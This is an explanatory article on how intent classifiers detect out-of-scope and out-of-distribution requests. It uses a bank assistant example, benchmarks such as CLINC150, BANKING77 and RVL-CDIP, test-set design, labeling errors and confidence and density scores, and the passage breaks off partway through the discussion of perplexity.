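# Out-of-scope and out-of-distribution inputs: how deployed classifiers can refuse requests they do not support

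## What makes a request unsupported, and what makes it unfamiliar

Out-of-scope detection is the task of recognizing that a user has asked a system for something it does not do, so that the system can refuse instead of acting on a wrong guess. It comes up wherever software sorts free-form requests into a fixed list of actions, such as in customer-service chatbots, voice assistants and speech-driven phone menus. Each action on the list is called an intent, and a request that matches none of them is unsupported, or out of scope. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) regard such requests as inevitable because most users do not know exactly what a system can do.

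Out-of-distribution detection, a neighboring field, deals with inputs that differ from a model's training data. It shares methods and much of its vocabulary with out-of-scope detection, but a request can be out of scope even if it looks just like the training data, and a supported request can look unlike anything in that data.

Suppose a bank runs an assistant with three intents: checking a balance, transferring money and reporting fraud. Real systems usually support more. Larson and colleagues' dataset, now known as CLINC150, covers 150 intents in ten domains, and BANKING77, a collection of customer-service questions, has 77 intents in banking alone.

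A large language model can sort requests. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for the ATLAS particle-physics experiment at CERN that uses a single language-model call to route every query before retrieving or writing anything. One route is for queries that are out of scope or unclear. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenAutoNLU* that smaller classifiers remain attractive where cost, response time or a need to run on the company's own machines makes a large model less suitable.

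### How an intent classifier reaches a label

To build a classifier, the bank collects example requests for each intent, labels them and trains a neural network on them. At run time the network handles a request in three steps. An encoder, usually a pretrained language model such as BERT, converts the text into a list of numbers, the embedding. In the models that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, tested, the list has 768 entries. A final layer multiplies the embedding by learned weights and adds learned constants, which gives one raw score per intent. The softmax function then turns the raw scores z₁, z₂ and z₃ into probabilities:

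pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The intent with the highest probability becomes the label. The probabilities of the bank assistant's three intents always add up to 100%, even for a question about football, so the classifier has no built-in way to express "none of these".

A football question won't necessarily split the probability evenly among the three intents, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 5, 1 and 1 give about 96%, 2% and 2%, and so do scores of −3, −7 and −7. A request that scores poorly on every intent can therefore get as high a top probability as one that scores well on the right intent.

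*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation for the overconfidence. It argues that a classifier estimates the probability of a label given that the input comes from the training distribution. This equals the probability that the input comes from that distribution and has the label, divided by the probability that it comes from that distribution. For an input unlike the training data, both probabilities may be small while their ratio is high. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, for example, the ratio is 0.9. The paper cites an earlier result in which a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a class probability of 91%.

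Training also does little to teach the network the features it would need to refuse unsupported requests. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is given an image of an airplane. The network has learned features that distinguish cats from dogs, and if the airplane shares some of them, it gets a confident label. The bank's classifier likewise needs only the features that separate its three intents. A sum of money and a recipient's name are good evidence that a request is for a transfer rather than a balance check, but a request to cancel a transfer may well contain both.

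The simplest remedy is a refusal threshold. The system uses the highest class probability as a confidence score and answers only if the score exceeds the threshold. Some detectors instead use a density score, which estimates how probable the text is under the training data, or a distance score, which measures how far the text's embedding is from the training examples. The three kinds of score fail on different inputs.

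### Two questions and four kinds of request

A request is in scope if the bank supports it, and in distribution if it resembles the examples the bank collected. Either can change without the other. If the bank withdraws its transfer service, "move 100 dollars to my savings" becomes unsupported even though its wording is the same. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made a similar change. They declared five of the fifteen banking intents in CLINC150 unsupported, including balance and transfer, and trained classifiers on the other ten.

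Requests fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are supported and whether they are familiar. The easiest kind is both, such as "what is the balance on my savings account". The system may still confuse such a request with another intent, or refuse it because the threshold is too strict. Refusing an in-scope request is called a false refusal. Each false refusal makes the user spend a few seconds rephrasing, and there can be many of them where ordinary requests make up most of the traffic. A threshold that refuses 5% of ordinary requests produces 500 false refusals in every 10,000.

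A request can also be supported but unfamiliar, as when a user writes "how much dosh have i got left" or speech recognition turns a spoken question into "watts my ballots". The main danger is false refusal, which Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) measured in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*. They matched intents with the same meaning across public datasets, then trained classifiers on one dataset's wording and tested them on another's. For example, a classifier trained on "how come my credit card isn't working" would be tested on "My card payment has been declined".

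For a detector that uses a distance score, the F1 score on supported intents, which combines precision and recall, fell from 92.1 on familiar wording to 71.9 on unfamiliar wording. In one run without the option to refuse, the classifier mislabeled only 2 of 30 unfamiliar questions about the date. With refusal switched on, the errors rose to 24, because the detector rejected questions that the classifier had labeled correctly. Dates were among the worst-affected intents, so a jump this large is not typical, but other intents are affected in the same way. Odd wording lowers the score of a supported request until it drops below the threshold. At the bank, a panicked customer trying to report fraud might be told that the assistant cannot help. Money would keep leaving the account, and the bank would also pay for a call to a human agent.

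Some unsupported requests look familiar, such as "cancel the transfer I sent to my brother this morning", which uses the words of a transfer request. The likely error is a wrong acceptance, in which the system treats the request as supported. The assistant may then start a second transfer when the user wanted to stop the first. Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers had much more trouble refusing requests of this kind. With five training examples per intent, a classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, refused 97% of requests from unrelated subjects but only 78% of unsupported banking requests, at the same accuracy on supported ones. Shared keywords do not fully explain the gap. When the researchers blanked out the words that two confusable intents had most in common, the classifier still assigned one question about when a water bill was due to the intent for checking the bill's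 amount, with 84% confidence.

"Who won the football last night" is both unsupported and unfamiliar. The main risk is again wrong acceptance. If the assistant replies with a savings balance, the user can see at once that the reply is wrong, and the harm is mostly to their trust in the assistant. A wrong acceptance is harder to notice when the chosen service resembles the right one, because the reply sounds relevant.

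Larson and colleagues generally consider wrongly accepting a request worse than wrongly refusing one, because wrong acceptance gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a refusal lets the user try again or learn what the system can do. That seems right for most requests, but the fraud report is an exception, since delaying it may do more harm than reading out a balance the user didn't ask for. Correctly refused requests also show the operator which services users want.

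### Counting the errors

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 900 in-scope requests and 100 unsupported ones, and the assistant refuses 45 of the in-scope requests and 80 of the unsupported ones. Its out-of-scope recall, the share of unsupported requests that it refuses, is 80%. The other 20 unsupported requests are wrong acceptances. The false-refusal rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Out-of-scope precision, the share of refusals that were correct, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. *Route Before Response* (2026), on routing in customer-service software, uses the names false dispatch and false block for a similar pair of errors.

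These figures all depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random unsupported request as more suspicious than a random in-scope one. If three in-scope requests get suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones get 0.5 and 0.9, the detector orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 83%. Random guessing would give 50%. A high AUROC means that the ranking separates the two groups well, but it does not show where to set the threshold.

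Papers differ in which class they count as positive, so it helps to check which mistake an error rate measures. Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate, which is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports a false-alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution inputs the detector wrongly flags while catching 95% of out-of-distribution inputs.

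### What the literature calls them

Zhang and colleagues divide unsupported requests by whether they fall within the system's subject area. For a banking system, an in-domain out-of-scope (ID-OOS) request is for a banking service the system doesn't offer, while an out-of-domain out-of-scope (OOD-OOS) request is for something unrelated to banking, such as an online TV show.

Image researchers more often use the terms near-OOD and far-OOD, and describe the difference in terms of shift. Semantic shift means new classes appear, while covariate shift means the inputs change but the set of classes stays the same, as when sketches replace photographs. *OpenOOD* (2022), an image benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only semantic shift, and far-OOD data as having obvious covariate shift too. Hsu and colleagues, who call covariate shift "non-semantic", tested the two shifts separately and together,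 much as above. They trained on photographs of one group of classes, then tested on sketches of the same classes, photographs of other classes, and sketches of other classes.

For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses the term "background shift". It divides an input's features into semantic features, which are relevant to the label, and background features, which are not. Film reviews and book reviews use roughly the same words of praise but different background vocabulary. The paper's example of semantic shift, a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, is close to the bank's problem.

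Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, conclude that for classification it addresses the same problem as out-of-distribution detection but uses different benchmarks. Open-set benchmarks usually divide one dataset by class, while out-of-distribution benchmarks bring in other datasets. Papers on dialogue systems also use the term "open intents". One of them, *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (2020), lists the out-of-scope requests from CLINC150 as "out-of-domain".

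| Name in the literature | Kind of request | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain out-of-scope (ID-OOS), near-OOD | Unsupported but familiar-looking | Cancel a transfer |
| Out-of-domain out-of-scope (OOD-OOS), far-OOD | Unsupported and unfamiliar | Football result |
| Covariate, background or non-semantic shift alone | Supported but unfamiliar | Balance request in slang |
| Semantic shift, open intent, unknown class | Any unsupported request | Cancel a transfer, football result |

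The match is approximate, since the authors drew their lines for different purposes and a real request can shift a little in both respects.

### Is every unsupported request out of distribution?

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, define unsupported requests as unfamiliar ones. They call utterances that the system supports in-domain and all others out-of-domain, and they formally define an out-of-domain utterance as one that comes from a different distribution than the training set. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, also treat deciding whether an input is in scope as out-of-distribution detection.

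Yang and colleagues offer a reasonable argument for this usage, which is that for most tasks "distribution" should refer to the distribution of labels. An intent the bank does not support is not in that distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, make the idea precise by considering inputs and labels jointly. A picture of a car is out of distribution for a dataset of animals because the picture and its label never occur together in that dataset. By the same reasoning, a request to cancel a transfer is out of distribution even if its wording is ordinary.

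Larson and colleagues distinguish out-of-scope from out-of-distribution requests. They observe that earlier tests of out-of-distribution detection used other datasets or held-out classes, so the test inputs came from a few coherent classes that differed substantially from the training data. Their own out-of-scope requests resemble in-scope ones in style and often in topic. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues also separate scope from subject when they divide unsupported requests into types.

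The joint definition is consistent, but at run time a detector has only the text, not the true label, and the text of a request to cancel a transfer may be quite probable under the training data. Someone building a detector will therefore find it more useful to apply "out-of-distribution" to the input alone. An input is then out of distribution if it is improbable under the training data, whether or not the system supports the request. Under this definition, the balance request in slang is both out of distribution and in scope.

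Researchers have also disagreed about whether inputs like that one are out of distribution. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), Hsu and colleagues counted all covariate-shifted examples as out of distribution, while later researchers counted them as in distribution because they thought a model ought to cope with them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes the later view and reports that detectors at the time relied too heavily on covariate shift, which made them prone to reject shifted inputs from known classes. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps decide only on inputs that closely match its training data. A bank could reasonably combine the two approaches by answering a garbled balance question and asking for confirmation of a garbled transfer.

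Even "scope" has a second meaning. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct. By that definition, retraining the classifier would change its scope even if the bank's services stayed the same.

### Nearness depends on the system

Many requests fall between cancelling a transfer and asking about football. Arshinov and colleagues use four grades of distance from supported requests. Close requests come from held-out intents in the same broad category as supported ones, and mid-distance requests come from other categories in the same dataset. Far requests come from a dataset in another domain, and very far ones are random strings of letters. For the bank, examples of the four grades might be cancelling a transfer, applying for a mortgage, setting an alarm and typing gibberish. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out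 of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an "adjacent" grade for inputs that overlap as much as possible with supported ones, such as the same face with a different expression.

Some benchmarks label a dataset near- or far-OOD by measuring how badly detectors do on it. *OpenOOD v1.5* does this for ImageNet, which has 1,000 diverse classes, but sorts test images by content when there are few supported classes. Measuring performance is a sensible way to label difficulty, but it makes any finding that detectors do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD datasets partly true by construction.

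The same requests can be close to what one system supports and far from what another does. Shaheen and Mendelson use CLINC150 as far-OOD data for a system whose supported data are posts from internet newsgroups, and as near-OOD data for a system that supports only some of CLINC150's intents. The dataset's official out-of-scope requests, which include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", are fairly close to what a general assistant with 150 intents supports. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of them against narrower systems and found that 4 were about banking and none were about credit cards. A bank assistant could correctly refuse the other 96 and still mistake an unsupported request to cancel a transfer for a request to make one, and send the money twice.

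## Defining the scope and collecting test requests of each kind

The name "transfer" doesn't specify whether the bank's transfer intent covers cancelling a transfer, so it doesn't settle whether the assistant should refuse that request. The bank has to write the scope down before it collects test requests, because people can't reliably label a request as unsupported if they have to guess what the system supports.

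RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages, gives an idea of how many errors the guessing can cause. It is the standard benchmark for sorting documents by type, which is much the same task as sorting requests into intents. It came with 16 category names, such as letter, invoice and resume, but no definitions. Eleven years later, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, wrote definitions and had people check every page. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Roughly half of the errors were pages that fit none of the 16 categories, so unsupported inputs had been given supported labels.

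### Writing a scope statement for each intent

A scope statement describes what the user wants, the variations that count (inclusions) and the similar requests that don't (exclusions). For transfers, the bank might write that the customer wants to send money from their account to another one. The statement would include transfers to other people and between the customer's own accounts, and exclude requests to cancel a transfer, change one or check whether one has arrived.

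In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) used language models to group 3,080 BANKING77 questions and write a description of each group. The first draft covered forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and setting up a PIN on a new card, but left out customers who had a working PIN and wanted a different one. A search found 40 questions of that kind, so the system added a group for them. Its description includes changing a PIN at a cash machine or while abroad, and excludes the three neighboring cases. The final group contained 34 questions, all of which belonged there. The system found the gap only because it tried its descriptions on questions it had not yet read. A bank can test its own descriptions in the same way with a few hundred real requests.

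If two intents are easy to confuse, the statement for each should exclude the other. In the same study, an early draft for a voice assistant had one category for directions and another for traffic conditions, and a check on new requests showed that the two were being confused. After the system rewrote both descriptions so that each ruled out the other, 14 of the 15 traffic requests were assigned to the correct category.

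A category description that states a general principle usually covers more requests than one that lists cases. The voice assistant's weather category covered any question that needs a weather lookup to answer. That includes "do i need a jacket", which doesn't mention the weather, and the classifier put 17 of 18 questions about clothing and umbrellas in the category. A description that is too narrow causes false refusals. The description for blocked bank accounts covered only customers asking why their account was blocked, so the classifier treated "how can i unfreeze my bank account" as out of scope. The classifier applied the description correctly, but CLINC150 counts that request as supported.

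Reading examples shows what a category contains more reliably than its name does. Larson and Leach read 1,000 pages from each category before writing their definitions, and found business cards among the resumes and receipts among the budgets. Someone who went by the names alone might well have collected both as unsupported documents. Larson and Leach assigned checks to budget because checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages they read and 3.8% of the invoices. Following existing labels makes sense for auditing a dataset that others already use, but a bank should go by what its software does. If its transfer service can schedule a payment for Friday, scheduled payments are in scope, however rare they are in the examples.

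Some requests match two intents. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which describes IBM's platform for building virtual assistants, gives the example of a user who wants to talk to an agent about a retirement account. The assistant has one intent for retirement accounts and another for reaching an agent. The second is correct, but a classifier may divide its probability between the two, and a refusal threshold could then reject a supported request. The scope statements therefore need a rule about which intent takes priority.

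The same paper shows why a keyword isn't enough to determine whether a request is in scope. An assistant has learned to handle "Can I buy a cell phone?", and its designer has listed "galaxy" as a synonym for cell phone, since Samsung sells phones under that name. One user writes about a galaxy as a huge collection of gas, dust and stars. Another asks, "what is the latest model of galaxy s series?" Both requests contain the keyword, but Qian and colleagues count both as out of scope. The first is about astronomy, and the second asks for product information, while the assistant only handles purchases. "I want to buy a galaxy" would be supported. The bank has the same problem with "transfer", which a customer may use when asking to send money, to stop a payment or to find out what a football club paid for a striker.

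### Labeling borderline requests

Even careful scope statements leave some requests unclear. For example, people may disagree about whether "can you send my brother the usual" is a request for a transfer. The bank should collect requests like this and have at least three people who know the scope statements answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each one, without seeing each other's answers.

Larson and Leach used those three answers with seven student volunteers, who worked through batches of 1,000 pages. Each batch came from one category and included that category's definition. The project lead then reviewed every "no", every "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers, and revised any definition that had failed to settle a case. This took about two years for 400,000 pages, but a bank with a few thousand test requests could do it in days.

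On a sample of 1,500 pages, the annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 87% of the time, kappa is (0.87 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.74. People usually call a value in that range substantial agreement, but the annotators still disagree on 13% of the items.

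Labelers can also disagree about requests. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024), three people judged whether each of 177 requests conveyed a particular intent, and all three agreed on 79% of them. Using a single labeler would have hidden the disagreement over the other fifth. The researchers settled these cases by majority vote, which is reasonable for measuring a dataset's quality. While the bank is still defining its scope, a split vote is also a sign that a scope statement is vague, so the bank should amend the statement and have people label the request again. It should keep requests that remain unclear in a separate file, since neither accepting nor refusing them is clearly an error. Larson and Leach likewise counted the roughly 1% of pages that remained uncertain as neither correct nor incorrect.

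### Four test sets

The bank can now fill a separate test set for each combination of supported or unsupported and familiar or unfamiliar.

| Test set | Example | Where to find requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, familiar | Ordinary balance question | Requests kept back from the training collection |
| Supported, unfamiliar | Balance question in slang | Another channel, dataset or group of users |
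| Unsupported, familiar | Cancel a transfer | Held-out intents, logs, purpose-written requests |
| Unsupported, unfamiliar | Football result | General out-of-scope collections |

Each set has to be large enough to estimate its own error rate. If the assistant refuses 80 of 100 unsupported banking requests, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 400 requests and the same refusal rate, it is about 4. These margins assume that the requests are independent, so they don't hold if the set includes twenty paraphrases of one complaint.

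Supported, familiar test requests are the easiest to collect, but they can be too similar to the training data. If one person wrote "send 50 dollars to my brother" for training and "send 80 dollars to my brother" for testing, a correct answer on the second shows little about how the classifier handles other people's wording. Larson and colleagues avoided this in CLINC150 by putting all of a crowd worker's supported queries into the same split (training, validation or test).

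RVL-CDIP had no such safeguard. Larson and Leach found that about 35% of its test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. They counted two copies of the same form with different entries as near-duplicates, much like the two requests to send money to a brother. Removing these pages lowered the trained models' accuracy by 1.8 to 4.2 points. The accuracy of image models that had never trained on the collection changed by −0.6 to +1.4 points, so the remaining pages weren't inherently harder. Reshuffling and resplitting the collection would not have helped, because the duplicates were spread throughout it. The bank should remove near-copies before it splits its requests.

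### How CLINC150 got its out-of-scope requests

Larson and colleagues first asked crowd workers to write questions and commands for an AI assistant on a range of topics. They grouped the results by hand into 150 intents in ten domains. Workers then supplied more examples of each intent by rephrasing queries or responding to short scenarios, for 20 cents a task. The dataset has 150 queries per intent, with 100 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

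Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were mistakes by workers who had tried to write a query for one of the 150 intents but produced one that matched none of them. These mistakes make good test material because the workers believed they were asking for a supported service. Workers wrote the other queries in response to prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, which the researchers hoped would lead them outside the assistant's scope.

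Only about 69% of the queries from those prompts were out of scope, so labeling them all that way would have mislabeled nearly a third. At that rate, a team needs about 1,450 prompted queries to get 1,000 usable ones, and someone who knows all the intents has to check each query, work the researchers call painstaking. A bank with three intents would probably lose fewer queries, since a stray request would have fewer intents to match.

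No prompt contributed more than four queries, and all the queries from one prompt went into the same split. If a gardening prompt had produced four questions about pruning roses, with two used for training and two for testing, a classifier could have rejected the test questions just by recognizing roses. Its test score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles requests on new subjects. The researchers split the 1,200 queries into 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

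For a bank, nearly all of this collection belongs in the unsupported, unfamiliar set, since Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues found only 4 banking queries in their sample of 100. High out-of-scope recall on it is therefore weak evidence that the assistant handles unsupported banking requests well, so the bank has to collect those requests separately.

### Finding unsupported requests about banking

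A common way to get unsupported requests in the system's own subject area is to remove some intents from a dataset of supported ones and train the classifier on the rest. Requests for the removed intents, which people have already labeled, then serve as test data. The test results depend on how the researcher chooses the intents to remove.

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues held out types of CLINC150 requests that resembled the ones they kept. In banking, for example, they held out questions about when a bill is due and kept questions about its amount. In credit cards, they held out requests for help improving a credit score and kept requests to see the score. For each subject, this gave them 350 unsupported test requests alongside 500 supported ones and CLINC150's 1,000 general queries. They meant the held-out requests to be confusing, so the error rates measure how well a classifier handles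 difficult cases. Many unsupported requests in a bank's ordinary traffic don't closely resemble any supported one, so these rates don't indicate how often the classifier would fail there.

On BANKING77, the same researchers instead held out 27 of the 77 intents at random. Qian and colleagues also chose at random, removing intents from several public datasets until they had taken out about a quarter of the training examples. Random choice stops a researcher from picking convenient cases, but it can remove both intents in a confusable pair. The 27 BANKING77 intents include both "verify my identity" and "unable to verify identity", so the classifier could not mistake one for the other. Difficulty also varies from draw to draw, so two papers that hold out BANKING77 intents may report results from quite different tests. A careful tester would repeat the draw several times and report the range.

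With both ways of choosing, the classifier under test differs from the one the bank will run, because it is trained without a third of the intents and misses whatever it would have learned from telling them apart. Held-out intents are also services that somebody thought worth supporting, with dozens of tidy examples each, while customers ask for many things that nobody has thought of. If the aim is to test requests that nobody foresaw, the tester must also keep examples of the held-out intents out of the training data. Qian and colleagues' training sets contain such examples, so a model that learns from them has already been exposed to the topics in the test.

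Test requests taken from logs of real traffic avoid the artificial classes, but a test set made only from requests the assistant refused is misleading. In the last section's example, the bank's assistant received 1,000 requests and refused 125, of which 80 were unsupported. On a test set of those 80, the same assistant would have a recall of 100%, because it had already refused every one. The 20 unsupported requests it missed are among the 875 it accepted, so a reviewer would have to read about 44 accepted requests, on average, to find one.

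Zhang, Singh and colleagues report that customers often use a negation such as "I don't want to order a drink" after a system has wrongly steered them toward an intent. To shorten the search, the bank can look for replies like that and label the request just before each one. Conversations that ended with a human agent are also likely to contain unsupported requests. Neither method finds customers who gave up without complaining, so the bank still needs a random sample of accepted requests to estimate how many unsupported ones it is missing.

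Language models can write test requests cheaply, but the labels need checking. Zhang, Singh and colleagues wanted requests that were worded like supported ones but did not express the supported intent. Just asking GPT-4 to negate a request was unreliable. For example, it changed "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta" to "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which still asks about the baggage rules. The researchers then wrote negated versions of each intent by hand, gave the model six worked examples and had it edit real requests to match the negated intents. When people checked a sample, 9 of the 59 negated requests still expressed the original intent. A bank that used such requests as unsupported examples without checking them would mislabel about 15% of them.

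The negated requests suit a test of familiar-looking requests because they shared many words with the training data, but they are a narrow type. A customer who writes "I don't want to make a transfer" isn't asking for anything, whereas one who wants to cancel a transfer needs a particular service. It would be better to give the model a list of services that the bank's branches offer but its assistant doesn't, and ask it for requests for each one. Even then, the requests would be a model's predictions of what customers would write. They are most useful for filling gaps between services, and logged requests are a better guide to how often each problem occurs.

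### Supported requests from a new source

The same researchers also generated supported requests with unfamiliar, indirect wording, such as "I feel like dancing" from someone who wants music. One model generated ten customer situations for each intent, and another wrote three requests for each situation. People reviewed 59 of these requests and judged that 52 conveyed the intended intent. Given ten examples per intent, the best of the four text-embedding models in the study classified 86% of the original requests correctly but only 34% of the indirect ones. The researchers point out that part of that drop may come from the labels, because an indirect request can fit more than one intent. For example, "I'm not sure I can make rent" might call for a balance or a transfer, so a test that allows only one answer would count a sensible choice as an error.

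Natural requests from another source are closer to what a bank will receive when it adds a phone line or opens to a new group of customers. The clearest example of how to build such a test uses documents. The pages in RVL-CDIP come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, date from 2006 or earlier and are nearly all scans of paper. Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, collected two new sets from web searches and DocumentCloud, a public archive with many government records. RVL-CDIP-N has 1,002 documents that belong to the original categories but come from other industries and are often recent. RVL-CDIP-O has 3,415 documents that belong to none of the categories, such as sheet music, court documents and schedules.

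The researchers took six classifiers trained on the original pages and measured their accuracy on RVL-CDIP-N. They then measured how well each classifier's confidence score separated supported documents from the unsupported ones in RVL-CDIP-O, using first the original test pages and then RVL-CDIP-N as the supported documents.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original source | Accuracy, new source | AUROC, original source | AUROC, new source |
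|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.5% | 66.8% | 88.1% | 64.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0% | 59.8% | 84.9% | 58.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.1% | 60.2% | 83.8% | 59.2% |
| AlexNet | 88.5% | 56.7% | 87.1% | 62.0% |
| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7% | 55.6% | 84.2% | 62.0% |
| DiT | 93.3% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 72.8% |

Both AUROC columns use the same unsupported documents, so the fall comes entirely from changing the supported ones. On the original test pages, a detector could do well partly because the unsupported documents came from a different source. When the supported documents also came from outside the original source, most classifiers scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Missing scanner marks don't seem to explain much of this, because when the researchers added artificial scanner noise to the new documents, accuracy barely changed for most models and fell for DiT.

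The supported and unsupported documents still differ somewhat in source, since about 60% of the unsupported ones came from web searches, against 12% of the supported ones. RVL-CDIP-N is also uneven, with resumes and handwritten pages making up over a third of it and four of the 16 categories missing, in some cases because the researchers could not find enough examples. The size of the drop is also specific to document images. In their later audit, Larson and Leach report that models using only the page image lost up to 28 points on the new source, while models using only the text lost 3 to 4. For a bank's text requests, Khosla and Gangadharaiah's experiment with different datasets' wording is a closer guide to the likely loss.

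The design still works for the bank, which should draw some supported and some unsupported requests from each source it uses. If every supported request comes from its own app and every unsupported one from CLINC150, a detector may learn to tell the sources apart. CLINC150's queries are all in lower case with no final punctuation, while BANKING77's have capitals and question marks. Anyone who combines the two datasets, as Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues did, should give both the same format first.

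### Wrong labels and high scores

Checking misses some labeling errors, even in a dataset built as carefully as CLINC150. Löwe and Silcock found examples by looking at where its labels disagreed with a language model's answers. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labeled out of scope, although weather is one of the 150 intents. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as PIN changes. Three requests about lost school report cards, including "my report card was lost help!", are labeled as lost bank cards.

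Labeling errors like these matter little when systems make many mistakes, but they matter more as scores rise. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests labeled unsupported are in fact supported. A perfect system would accept those 20 and score 98% on out-of-scope recall. A system can score above 98% only by wrongly refusing some of them. A score of 99% requires at least 10 wrong refusals, and higher scores require more.

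Mislabeled supported requests distort the false-refusal rate in the same way. The language model in Löwe and Silcock's test assigned 96 of CLINC150's 4,500 supported test queries to "out of scope", an apparent false-refusal rate of 2.1%. Eight of the 96 were the name changes and report cards, which the model correctly refused.

In RVL-CDIP the problem is much larger. Larson and Leach's review found 2,511 test pages, about 6% of the total, that fit no category. A perfect detector would refuse them all and appear to have a false-refusal rate above 6%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of supposedly supported pages, as is common in papers, the detector would have to accept some of the unsupported pages.

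The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, which is higher than the share of test labels that are correct. This is possible because the training set contains the same errors as the test set. On 1,166 test pages whose labels Larson and Leach had corrected, LayoutLMv3, one of the most accurate models, gave the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the correct one 16% of the time. When they scored 15 trained models against the corrected test labels, 13 improved, and the two that got worse were those that had scored highest before.

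This also limits how many of the errors software can find. A common method flags labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, which works if errors are rare and scattered but fails when the model has learned them. RVL-CDIP contains hundreds of copies of a placeholder page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of them labeled as advertisements. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 copies in the test set as advertisements. The method would therefore have missed the 43 copies labeled as advertisements and flagged only the other 11, which a hurried reviewer might have wrongly relabeled as advertisements too.

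## Which scores detect which kind of request

With a test set for each kind of request, the bank can compare scoring methods. Much of the published work uses five scores: maximum softmax probability, perplexity, the likelihood ratio between two language models, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbor distance. A developer can compute all five without examples of unsupported requests.

### Confidence scores

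Maximum softmax probability is the highest of the softmax probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

confidence(x) = max(p₁, p₂, p₃)

Suppose the bank's assistant refuses any request with a confidence below 0.7. The raw scores below are invented and listed in the order balance, transfer, fraud.

| Request | Raw scores | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the balance on my savings account | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | Gives the balance |
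| Cancel the transfer I sent to my brother this morning | 1, 5, 0 | 0.98 | Starts a transfer |
| Who won the football last night | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.39 | Refuses |

The assistant refuses only the football question at this threshold. To refuse the cancellation as well, the bank would have to raise the threshold to about 0.98, and the assistant would then refuse every supported request that scored 0.97.

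Some detectors use the raw scores without the softmax, taking either the largest one or the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. That logarithm is 6.0 for the balance question, 5.0 for the cancellation and 1.3 for the football question. Raw scores can reveal that an input scores poorly on every intent, which softmax hides, but the cancellation still scores much like a supported request. *CORE* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, points out that no score of this type can detect an unsupported input that gets confident raw scores, as near-OOD images often do.

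### Density scores

A language model processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, p(x). Long texts have low probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so perplexity averages over the number of tokens, T:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

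If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has a probability of 1/256 and a perplexity of 4. Repeating these probabilities over eight tokens lowers the text's probability to 1/65,536 but leaves the perplexity at 4. To build a detector, the bank would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on its supported requests and refuse any request with a high perplexity. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses a formula without the minus sign, which gives the reciprocal of perplexity, so low values are suspicious in that paper.

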